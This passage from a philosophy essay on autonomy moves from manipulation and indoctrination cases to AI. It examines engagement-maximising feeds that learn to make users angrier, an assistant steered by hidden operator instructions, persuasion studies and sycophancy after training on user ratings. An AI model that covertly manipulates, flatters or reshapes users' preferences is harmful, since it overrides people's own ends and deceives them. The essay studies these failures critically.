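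Critics think both tests can also clear people they shouldn't. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who has friends and does well in her studies, but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her hair and cosmetics. He objects that she absorbed these standards so deeply that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched it happen. The same could be true of the deferential wife, though another woman with the same upbringing might be furious to learn that her parents had taught her brother to expect a wife like her. Someone who thinks her opinions count for less than her husband's may want to ask him how she ought to feel, which complicates the otherwise attractive idea of letting each woman's own reaction decide.

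Mele's own condition, which he states for moral responsibility, depends on what the new values replaced. His strongest examples are more drastic than Beth's. In one, an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, which someone gave her overnight. Few of us would blame her for what she does that day. Mele holds that a person does not act freely and is not responsible for an act if four things are true. First, until the manipulation, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Second, she was responsible for having those values. Third, recent manipulation that she didn't consent to and isn't to blame for suddenly transformed them and made the act attractive. Fourth, she now either can't bring herself to do otherwise or can do so only because of other values the manipulators gave her.

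Beth meets these conditions if her old values ruled out wanting to work as Ann does. The deferential wife doesn't, because nobody replaced values that she had built up for herself. She may still not be autonomous, since Mele describes only one way of failing to act freely, and there may be others.

Mele stops there because of the imagined case of Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult, with a full set of values and the power to drop any she dislikes. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for the very first thing she does. Responsibility therefore shouldn't require a history of shaping one's own values, only the absence of the wrong kind of history. Small implants may not matter much either. In another of Mele's examples, Phil has long believed that nobody deserves praise or blame, until someone changes this belief overnight. On Saturday he helps build a house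 for charity, as he often does. His view of what he deserves is new, but his old kindness still explains why he helps, and most people would give him credit for it.

### What the deferential wife lacks

Ann and Beth now have the same values, so their values can't explain why one of them seems more in charge of her life than the other. The deferential wife's case is different, because the problem seems to lie entirely in what she values. Some philosophers therefore say that certain desires can't be autonomous, however a person acquired them. Hill thought that the wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. *Self-respect reconsidered* (Hill 2012) says that someone may be unaware of her equal status or may value it less than she should. Susan Babbitt thinks that a life of subservience is against the wife's objective interests, and that better information wouldn't be enough to free her, because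 servility has become part of who she is.

Garnett raises a difficulty for such views. A person who lives by false values may still be governing herself, though badly, just as a country that elects fools still governs itself. We can't easily answer that the false values aren't part of her true self, because people can identify with almost anything, and the wife may have been deferential for as long as she can remember. So even if she is mistaken about her own worth, her critics still need to explain why the mistake makes her less autonomous.

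For Westlund, motives belong to a person when she is answerable for them, which means she is disposed to respond when other people challenge her reasons. This explanation doesn't depend on a true self, an idea she says has never strongly tempted her in her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*. Suppose a friend asks the wife whether moving to a new city will be good for her. If she says only that her husband thinks so, and has nothing to add when pressed, she is not answering for herself. But a woman who accepts a subordinate role on religious grounds can be autonomous if she listens to her critics and replies to them, even if they never convince her.

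The deferential wife seems to lack answerability, but Beth has it. She can defend long hours as well as Ann can, and if the psychologists were thorough, she will use Ann's arguments. Natalie Stoljar also doubts that answerability excludes enough people, because those who have embraced an oppressive ideal are often confident about explaining it. Benson's student could probably explain fluently why looks matter.

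Garnett thinks the wife's autonomy is diminished because she lets another person rule her, and that her inability to justify herself is only a symptom of this. When her husband wants her to invite the Hendersons, his wanting it is by itself a very strong reason for her to do so, and she would have had an equally strong reason to invite anyone else he named. Someone facing a robber is in a similar position, since she has just as much reason to hand over her ring as her purse, depending on which he demands. Unlike the robber's victim, though, the wife gives herself this reason rather than having it forced on her at gunpoint.

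We can test whether someone is deferring in this sense by asking what she would do if the other person wanted something different. Garnett imagines a woman who has always dreamed of grand dinners and Chanel dresses, and who marries a man who wants the same for his wife. She seems deferential, but she would look for another husband if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda. Another woman might put her husband's interests far above her own and, for that reason, refuse to buy him cigarettes. She is devoted to his good but doesn't simply follow his will. If he gives her nothing in return, the marriage is unfair to her, but Garnett denies that she lacks autonomy, because the devoted parent of a baby would then lack it too.

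He concludes that the deferential wife is "autonomously nonautonomous", like a woman who has always wanted to be a soldier and enlists in wartime. The soldier freely chose a life in which she must follow orders. The wife may likewise have chosen a life in which her husband makes the decisions. This seems a better description than calling her simply autonomous or simply nonautonomous, because it explains both why other people should hesitate to interfere with her marriage and why they might not want such a marriage for their daughters.

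Beth doesn't defer to the dean, and would probably argue if he told her to take a holiday. Explaining her case requires the broader account in Garnett's *The Autonomous Life*, which treats autonomy as resistance to being subject to other people's wills. If you change what someone prefers to get her to do something, you subject her to your will unless she would endorse your intention if she knew about it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist endorses the hypnotist's efforts to make her quit, but would not endorse a secret attempt to make her want to buy the hypnotist's book. Garnett adds that the endorsement must not itself come from earlier subjection to someone's will, so Beth's gratitude after the brainwashing does not excuse the dean.

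Beth may still be hard to manipulate in general, and one stroke of bad luck need not make her whole life less autonomous. The deferential wife is easy for her husband to direct every day. Both women have lost authorship of their ends, but Beth set her own until the dean replaced them, while the wife has largely let someone else set hers. That difference may be why theories built to explain one case have such trouble explaining the other.

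### Sour grapes

Sometimes a person's circumstances shape a desire without anyone installing it. Jon Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. His example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Unlike a fox who tastes the grapes and finds them sour, he has learned nothing about them. He changed his mind because it relieved the discomfort of wanting what he can't have, and he doesn't know that this is the reason.

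Other writers use the term for preferences that people acquire through lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something that women who depended on their husbands had to put up with. Unlike the fox, a woman in her position may never have seriously wanted anything else.

Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that a preference can be fully autonomous even when a person formed it in bad conditions and it is bad for her basic flourishing. She warns against setting such preferences aside and giving people what they would have wanted in better circumstances. On her view, we can say that a woman deserves a better life without saying that she is unfit to judge for herself. If outsiders decide that she lacks autonomy, they may feel free to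 stop listening to her.

Outsiders can also mistake a bargain for an adapted desire. Suppose an aid worker meets a mother who gives most of the meat to her sons. She may believe that boys deserve more, or she may not believe this but know that her sons will have to support her when she is old. Overruling her at mealtimes would insult her in the first case and threaten her support in old age in the second. A pension or a wage of her own would leave the choice with her. If she then began dividing the meat equally, the aid worker would learn that she had favored her sons because she depended on them.

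Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of Muslim women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but they also say that it brings them propriety and superior standing. Narayan refuses to regard such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She would treat an adult's choice as autonomous unless the person has a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or someone has literally coerced her. This standard seems sensible as a limit on what a government may do. It gives much less guidance on how a woman's friends should talk to her, or how she should think about her own life, because it counts the deferential wife as fully autonomous.

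People can influence others without overriding them by helping them to reflect. Diana Meyers praises some education programmes on female genital cutting for doing this. One programme asked women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to a different culture. The organisers presumably hoped that the women would give up the practice, but a woman could still disagree with them after reflecting.

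### Education and indoctrination

Those women already had values to reflect on, but young children have hardly any, and parents teach them to share and tell the truth long before they can understand an argument for it. If a desire belonged to someone only when nobody else had given it to her, no one would have any desires of her own. Garnett accepts that our parents and teachers subject all of us to their wills to some degree. We could escape this completely only by creating ourselves from nothing, which is probably impossible and would cut our ties to the people who raised us.

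He compares two imaginary schools that both teach pupils what the staff take to be true and good. Enlightened College also teaches them to question these lessons, whereas Indoctrination High makes sure they never learn how. Twenty years later, a typical graduate of Indoctrination High still believes everything he was taught. A graduate of Enlightened College has revised much of what she was taught, so she often acts in ways her teachers never intended. Even where she still agrees with them, they had less control over her, because their teaching made it only fairly likely that she would share their views at forty.

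On this view, education differs from indoctrination in leaving a child able to revise her values. One advantage of the view is that it lets parents teach values before a child can understand the reasons for them. A father doesn't have to reason with his two-year-old about biting, as long as he doesn't stop her from asking about such things when she is older.

But a school can teach critical thinking selectively. Its pupils might learn to criticize the claims of every political party except the one that runs the school. And as Garnett says, a graduate of Enlightened College revises her beliefs in light of other things she has learned. If her teachers had chosen everything she read and everyone she met, she might reason very well and still reach the conclusions they wanted. So a child needs some contact with people who live differently, as well as the ability to think about what she sees.

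The capacity to revise one's values also can't be all that matters for adults. Even if the dean left Beth's critical abilities intact, she would still be using them from a starting point he chose. Her complaint is that he overrode the values she already had. Could the same complaint explain what is wrong with indoctrinating children?

For some children, how they acquired their values can affect whether they are responsible for acting on them. Mele describes Mickey, a nice little boy who is just becoming old enough to be responsible for what he does. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Michael McKenna argues that a child's first values are a matter of luck anyway, so how Mickey got his makes no difference to his responsibility. Mele answers that blaming Mickey would be unfair. The boy had already learned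 from the results of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some control over what he valued, and without the manipulators he would probably not have been nasty. Mele seems to be right. Mickey's mother would feel that someone had taken her son's character from him, even though he had made only a small part of it himself.

A newborn, however, has no values to override, so this test would let parents do whatever they liked as long as they started early. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raises him to admire cruelty. JoJo grows up to share his father's values completely. His father overrode no earlier values, but Wolf thinks the upbringing has left JoJo unable to tell right from wrong.

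The test also rules out too much if applied to every change of values. Suppose a teacher spends a year getting a bully to listen to the children he has hurt and to look after the younger ones, and he becomes kind. She has changed his values as much as an overnight implant could have, but he could argue with her along the way, and he changed because of what he saw and felt. Overriding someone's values is therefore most troubling when the people doing it bypass that person's judgement, as the dean's psychologists did.

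Whether influence is legitimate doesn't depend only on whose ends it serves. Parents who raise their youngest daughter to believe she must never marry, so that she will stay at home and nurse them, have imposed their end on her before she could form her own. But parents can also indoctrinate a child for her own sake. The deferential wife's parents may have punished her questions because they sincerely believed that obedience would keep her safe and make her happy. Selfish motives don't always spoil an education either. A shopkeeper may teach his daughter arithmetic only because he needs someone to mind the till, and she may use it to leave home and become an engineer.

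So whom the teaching serves doesn't settle whether it is education, but it does help us identify the wrong. The daughter who stays at home to nurse her parents can complain that they used her, as Beth can complain about the dean, while the deferential wife's complaint is that her parents decided too much for her. If the dean had brainwashed Beth only because he thought she would be happier, she would have the second complaint, and it would still be serious. Knowing people's motives can also help us anticipate what they will do. Parents who need a daughter at home have a reason to discourage her from asking whether she must stay, while the shopkeeper has no such reason to keep his daughter from thinking about numbers.

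For children, the best guide seems to be whether they can later question what they learned and get to see other ways to live. Religious parents can meet this standard without hiding what they believe. They can take their daughter to church, teach her to pray and hope that she will always want to. They would fail it if they punished her for doubting, or kept her away from her uncle because he had left the church. If she talks to her uncle, thinks about what he tells her and still keeps her parents' faith all her life, they have not made that decision for her.

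## A feed that pursues engagement

Parents who raise a daughter in their faith want her to believe certain things. The software that orders the posts on her phone can also change what she wants, although nobody designed it to make her live a certain way. Engineers call this software a recommender system. It selects items such as posts, videos or products from a large stock and ranks them for each user.

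Large social media platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. A simple system might multiply each probability by a weight, say ten for a reply and one for a like, and add up the results. If Ruth has a 5% chance of replying to one post and a 10% chance of liking it, that post scores 0.6. If she has a 1% chance of replying to another and a 40% chance of liking it, that one scores 0.5. The feed therefore puts the first post higher, although she is much more likely to enjoy the second.

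Ruth opens an app to find out what happened today or to see her cousin's baby. The company that runs it wants her clicks and her time because it sells advertising. These ends are often compatible, as the baker's and his customer's are, but Ruth also clicks on things she wouldn't have chosen to see.

### Forty rounds

Suppose a feed shows Ruth one post in each of forty rounds. Each post is either news or outrage. Outrage posts are written to make her angry at somebody. She clicks on news with probability 0.6. She clicks on outrage with probability 0.5 at first, but every outrage post she sees raises that probability by 0.01.

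A system that looks one step ahead shows her news, because she clicks on news with probability 0.6 and on outrage with probability 0.5. The comparison is the same in every round, so the system always shows news, for an expected 40 × 0.6 = 24 clicks. A system that plans for all forty rounds shows her only outrage. Her probability of clicking rises from 0.50 in the first round to 0.89 in the last, averaging 0.695, for an expected 27.8 clicks. Afterwards she clicks on outrage with probability 0.9 and still clicks on news with probability 0.6.

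In the first ten rounds, showing outrage gets the system about half a click less than showing news. The system makes up the difference only if it runs long enough. The two plans tie over 21 rounds, and outrage gets more clicks over any longer period. Mixing the two kinds of post never gets more clicks than the better of the two pure plans, because each outrage post increases the clicks that later outrage posts get.

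The system can learn to make Ruth angrier without being told to, just from records showing that people who have seen more outrage click on it more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose a system can permanently switch someone from one set of preferences to another, and can then get more reward per round on average than it ever could without the switch. If it maximises reward and plans far enough ahead, it will make the switch.

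Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy. If Ruth's brother-in-law had already sent her eleven outrage posts, she would click on outrage with probability 0.61, and even the one-step system would show her outrage from then on. Short planning also makes clickbait worse, because a misleading headline gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

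### Ruth before and Ruth after

After round forty, Ruth might well say that the feed has become better at giving her what she likes, even though she might have been appalled before round one to learn what it would do to her. Philosophers disagree about how much a person's later approval of a desire can show that it is their own, and a system designer has to decide whether to go by Ruth's earlier judgment or her later one.

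Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that designers should estimate such changes before they release a system. They train a model on records of what earlier users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. To decide which changes are worrying, designers compare them with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust. One candidate for a safe shift is no change, so that Ruth keeps her initial preferences. The other is the way her preferences would develop "naturally", ideally if she could take in everything on offer. Since nobody can do that, the paper instead uses the way her preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random.

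We can apply both standards to Ruth by asking how often she would have clicked if her preferences had changed only in the safe way. The first standard uses her initial preferences, with which she would have clicked on 20 of 40 outrage posts and 24 of 40 news posts, so news does clearly better. The second uses the preferences that a random feed would have given her. That feed would also show her outrage about half the time, and she would gradually click on it more, so news does barely better, with 24 clicks to 23.9 for outrage.

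In the paper's experiments, the penalised system maximises the equally weighted sum of actual engagement and the two hypothetical scores. For Ruth, news then scores 72 and outrage 71.7, but outrage would win again over 42 rounds or more. A random feed is also a strange substitute for nature, since without any feed Ruth might have read a newspaper or gone for a walk.

The experiments used simulated users. A system that planned ahead scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. Judged by users' "natural" preferences, however, the planning system scored −1.09 and the other scored 2.01. With the penalties, the planning system's score by that standard rose to 4.57, and its engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop in engagement slight, but it is nearly 30%, and a company that depends on engagement would surely notice. They also chose a setting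 in which changing users' preferences would increase engagement. So the experiments show that penalties can restrain a system that would otherwise shift preferences, but they don't measure how much real feeds shift them.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider the question about Ruth in general terms. They use "cognitive state" to mean everything that affects how a person rates what a system does, including her beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system might do. In their main example, a man rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates seeing more at +100. No single policy is best by both ratings, so the designer must choose between them or combine them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this.

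| Standard | Whose judgement counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Changing her, if her later satisfaction outweighs her earlier displeasure |
| Final reward | The person she ends up as | Any change that leaves her pleased with what happened |
| Initial reward | The person she was at the start | Holding her to old preferences, or steering her into a life she will come to dislike |
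| Natural shifts reward | The people she would have become without the system | Any influence those people would favour, which may still push her off her natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Only conduct that leaves her preferences to develop as they would have without the system |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, with no thought for later | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
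| Privileged reward | The one version of her that the designer considers correct | Whatever that version favours |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | Only influence that every version rates at least as highly as having no system |

Recommenders that plan ahead to maximise total clicks come closest to the first standard. In the conspiracy example, three rounds are enough for converting the man to increase their total clicks. The final-reward standard is even more permissive, since it would accept the judgement of Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, that the dean did her a favour.

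Going by the person's initial judgement also has problems, though it seems safer. If the man already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first measures his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, and will draw him back if he begins to doubt. Following initial judgements may also change people. In an example the paper adapts from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

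ParetoUD, the standard Carroll and colleagues propose, avoids doing anything that any of these selves would consider harmful. This may leave the system unable to do anything. In the conspiracy example, it can only leave the man alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

It also points out that the same mathematics fits a different story. Suppose the feed plays Ruth music, with string quartets in place of the outrage posts and pop songs in place of the news. She finds quartets a little dull at first, but each one she hears makes her slightly more likely to want another. The probabilities and the best plan are the same, yet most people would be glad to have had their taste broadened. So we can't tell from a record of Ruth's clicks whether the feed has wronged her.

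The difference may lie in what Ruth would have thought of the change in herself, rather than of the posts. At the start she likes quartets no better than outrage, but she might hope to grow fond of quartets and dread becoming an angrier person. The paper states that its formalism can't directly express preferences about being changed. Asking Ruth about these preferences beforehand seems a better guide than any of the eight standards, though an imperfect one, since people sometimes resist an education they would have been right to accept.

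### What people click and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested how well Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The users then read all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

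Overall, users rated Twitter's selection slightly higher than the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. Twitter's picks also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking, so at least in politics, they spent more time with a selection that didn't match what they said they wanted to read.

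Platforms could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. These were less angry and less hostile, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Ruth's considered wishes may therefore include being angry at other people. But the simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform could search far more posts to find civil ones from the other side.

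This audit captured a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranking changed anyone. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked for such changes. In the summer of 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current political news became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. People who made the opposite switch showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other.

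Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Similarly, showing Ruth news after round forty wouldn't undo what the outrage did. So being able to turn off an algorithm protects people less than it seems to. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone regretted the change, and some people may have found writers they were glad to read.

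*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025, describes an experiment that changed the ranking itself for 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. For seven days, a browser extension lowered posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms in some people's feeds, and added more of them to other people's. Compared with control groups, the first group's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and the second group's cooled by 2.5. The researchers found no significant change in how often people reposted or liked posts, though they say a larger study might.

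Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months, with 9,386 users. One raised posts that showed compassion or curiosity and lowered insults, while another inserted news from 95 outlets. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. People spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but about 20 seconds more on X. The effects were small, and the study's browser extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But the results suggest that a platform could make its feed less divisive without losing much business.

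Reducing political hostility is a better goal than selling advertising, but someone else has still chosen it for the user. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Users in the study by Stray and colleagues reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly when the feed added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The participants in both studies had agreed to take part in research, but a platform that quietly did the same to everyone would be treating its users much as Google treated the drivers it sent on slower routes to ease traffic.

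A platform could instead let Ruth choose the goal and use software only to find the means. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. But few people would adjust 78 settings. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using X's default algorithmic feed. A platform that offered such a tool would therefore still have to choose a sensible feed for everyone who ignored it.

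### Manipulation without a manipulator

Has a system that shows Ruth forty outrage posts manipulated her? She can't see how it ranks posts, but that isn't enough to make it manipulation, because hiding an influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulating someone. Most other accounts require a manipulator with a mind. Noggle's account requires the manipulator to have a view of how people ought to think and feel, and a ranking system has no such view. Renzo's requires the manipulator to act intentionally, which a program can't do unless maximising a number counts as having an intention.

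Michael Klenk thinks that manipulation is closer to negligence. A manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone because it will work, and doesn't care whether it shows her any reason to do what he wants. Klenk compares this to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which a speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true. Iago plans every detail of his scheme against Othello but doesn't care whether it shows Othello any reason to act as Iago wants. The description fits Ruth's feed well, because the system selected outrage for its effect on her clicks and would have done so whether or not the posts gave her good reason to be angry. A chronological feed also takes no account of reasons, but it doesn't select posts for their effect on her.

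Still, only someone who could have taken care can be negligent, so a river that floods a house isn't. So Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates manipulating from being manipulated. On his account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the source of the influence has intentions. If Iago had been a robot, Othello would still have been manipulated. If Othello had suspected his wife because of a bad dream, his belief would have been just as false, but nobody would call it manipulated. And if she really had been unfaithful, he could still complain about how Iago led him to believe it.

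To apply this to Ruth, we have to say what injustice the feed did her. She may have a right not to have a company provoke her anger for profit, but that is close to what we were trying to establish. Klenk allows the injustice to be minor, even trivial, and expects to find one in every case we would call manipulation. This makes the account hard to test, because people will find a small injustice in the feed if they already think it manipulated Ruth, and otherwise will say that it only showed her some posts.

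Jessica Pepp and her colleagues, and Sven Nyholm, have proposed looser senses in which a machine can manipulate people without intending to. One way to loosen the word is to ask why an influence is there, regardless of what anyone intended. Suppose a shopkeeper rearranges her stock at random every week and keeps whatever arrangement sells most. After a year, the sweets are next to the till at a four-year-old's eye level. She has never thought about children, but the sweets are there because children pester their parents for them. It seems natural to call the arrangement manipulative, and Ruth's feed is similar. This sense of the word helps describe what is happening to people, but it doesn't tell us whom to blame.

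To judge responsibility, we have to look at the people who built the system. The company chose to maximise clicks and chose how far ahead the system should plan. If its engineers saw in testing that users were becoming angrier and released the system anyway, they are like a shopkeeper who leaves the sweets where they are after parents have explained the problem to her. If they never checked, they were careless about its effects on people, and unlike the program, they could have taken care. If the simulations that Carroll and colleagues propose work on real users, they would make it harder to plead ignorance. If nobody could have foreseen the change, then what happened to Ruth at first is more like a fever that alters someone's values than like the dean's brainwashing. But once the company finds out, it is responsible for letting the system continue.

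Under European Union law, too, effects matter as well as purposes. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, forbids them to design or run their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Nobody has to prove intent. But the rule is usually aimed at tricks such as making a service hard to cancel, and it is less clear that the order of posts can break it when users can read each post and scroll past. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them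 to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Ruth's feed would probably fall outside this ban, because nobody set out to manipulate her and a few extra clicks on angry posts aren't significant harm. A company would have a much weaker defence if it knew its feed was drawing teenagers with eating disorders towards videos about starving themselves, and kept it running because they watched to the end.

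## An assistant that advises, agrees and persuades

A feed can change what people want, but people are much more likely to ask an AI assistant what to do with their lives. Clara, who has kept the accounts of a furniture company for nine years, tells an assistant everything she dislikes about the job and asks whether she should leave. It asks about her savings and gives her reasons on both sides, so it can influence her as a friend's advice does, by giving her reasons to weigh for herself.

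The assistant could still answer without regard to Clara's ends. Suppose she is using it on a careers website, and the company that runs the site, which developers call the operator, has told the assistant, in instructions she can't see, to steer people towards its £900 retraining course. Or suppose nobody is selling anything, but the company that built the assistant trained it partly on users' ratings, and users like answers that agree with them. Clara sounds fed up, so it tells her that leaving would be brave. Or suppose the advice is honest and sensible, but Clara has spent all year asking the assistant what to cook and how to answer her sister's messages, and she now does whatever it suggests without asking herself whether she wants to.

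Only the sale plainly replaces Clara's end with someone else's. Flattery gives her what she wants to hear tonight and hinders what she is ultimately trying to achieve, but it also serves the company's interest in good ratings. If she lets the assistant decide out of habit, there may be no rival end. Telling her about the course would help with the sale but not with the habit.

### A hidden aim

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested something close to the careers website. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal and let it talk to people. Across nine studies in Britain, the United States and India, 10,101 participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the American version of the investment task, each person divided an imaginary $1,000 between a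 steady fund and a risky one, aiming for the most profit over five years. About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one fund. The rest chatted with the model, which argued for whichever fund the researchers had assigned it. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

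In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. But the extra tactics often made little difference. In the investment task, both versions of the model reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and persuaded more people to stake a small bonus on their choice. The two versions did not differ significantly on either measure. People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, perhaps because it used those appeals most on people who were already resisting. The model was least effective in the supplement task, where the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

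So an operator may not need to tell its assistant to manipulate anyone. The careers website could tell its assistant to promote the course and never lie, and Clara might still sign up.

These results don't show that anyone served the model's goal in place of their own. Akbulut and colleagues call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. Someone who moved her money to the steady fund may simply have understood the risks better. The study counted the model's tactics and measured how well it persuaded people. To find out whether the model also replaced their goals with its own, researchers could reveal the hidden goal afterwards and ask people whether they stood by their choice.

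### More claims than anyone can check

An assistant can also be very persuasive without using guilt or false urgency. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

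The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but still lost.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when they slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

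In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this wore off. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. That is reassuring about opinions but less so about resignations, because Clara only has to believe she should leave for long enough to hand in her notice.

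The study by Hackenburg and colleagues raises a difficulty for the view that giving people reasons is enough to respect them. Clara can weigh three reasons for leaving her job, but if she gets 37 in a quarter of an hour and can't tell which are true, she is likely to be impressed by how many there are. The study measures persuasion, though, and someone who gave 40 pence to a children's charity may have been glad to do it.

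### What people reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and unintentionally made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

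OpenAI's training rewarded answers that people liked at the time, and people like agreement. Nothing in this account suggests that the company wanted people to act rashly. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw flattery as an industry-wide problem and thought fixing it would take substantial changes in how companies train their models.

Flattery isn't always harmful. Praising a nervous colleague's slides can help him through a meeting he wants to get through. But Clara asked for help with a decision, and if the assistant would have praised her as warmly for staying as for leaving, its praise gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

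*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how often such things happen. It covers about 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. The models graded each relevant conversation, on a scale from none to severe, for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written for her.

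| What the conversation could distort | An example from Clara's case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | It confirms her guess that her manager is plotting against her | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | It rules that loyalty to an employer is weakness, and she accepts the ruling | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action | It writes her resignation letter and she sends it unread | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

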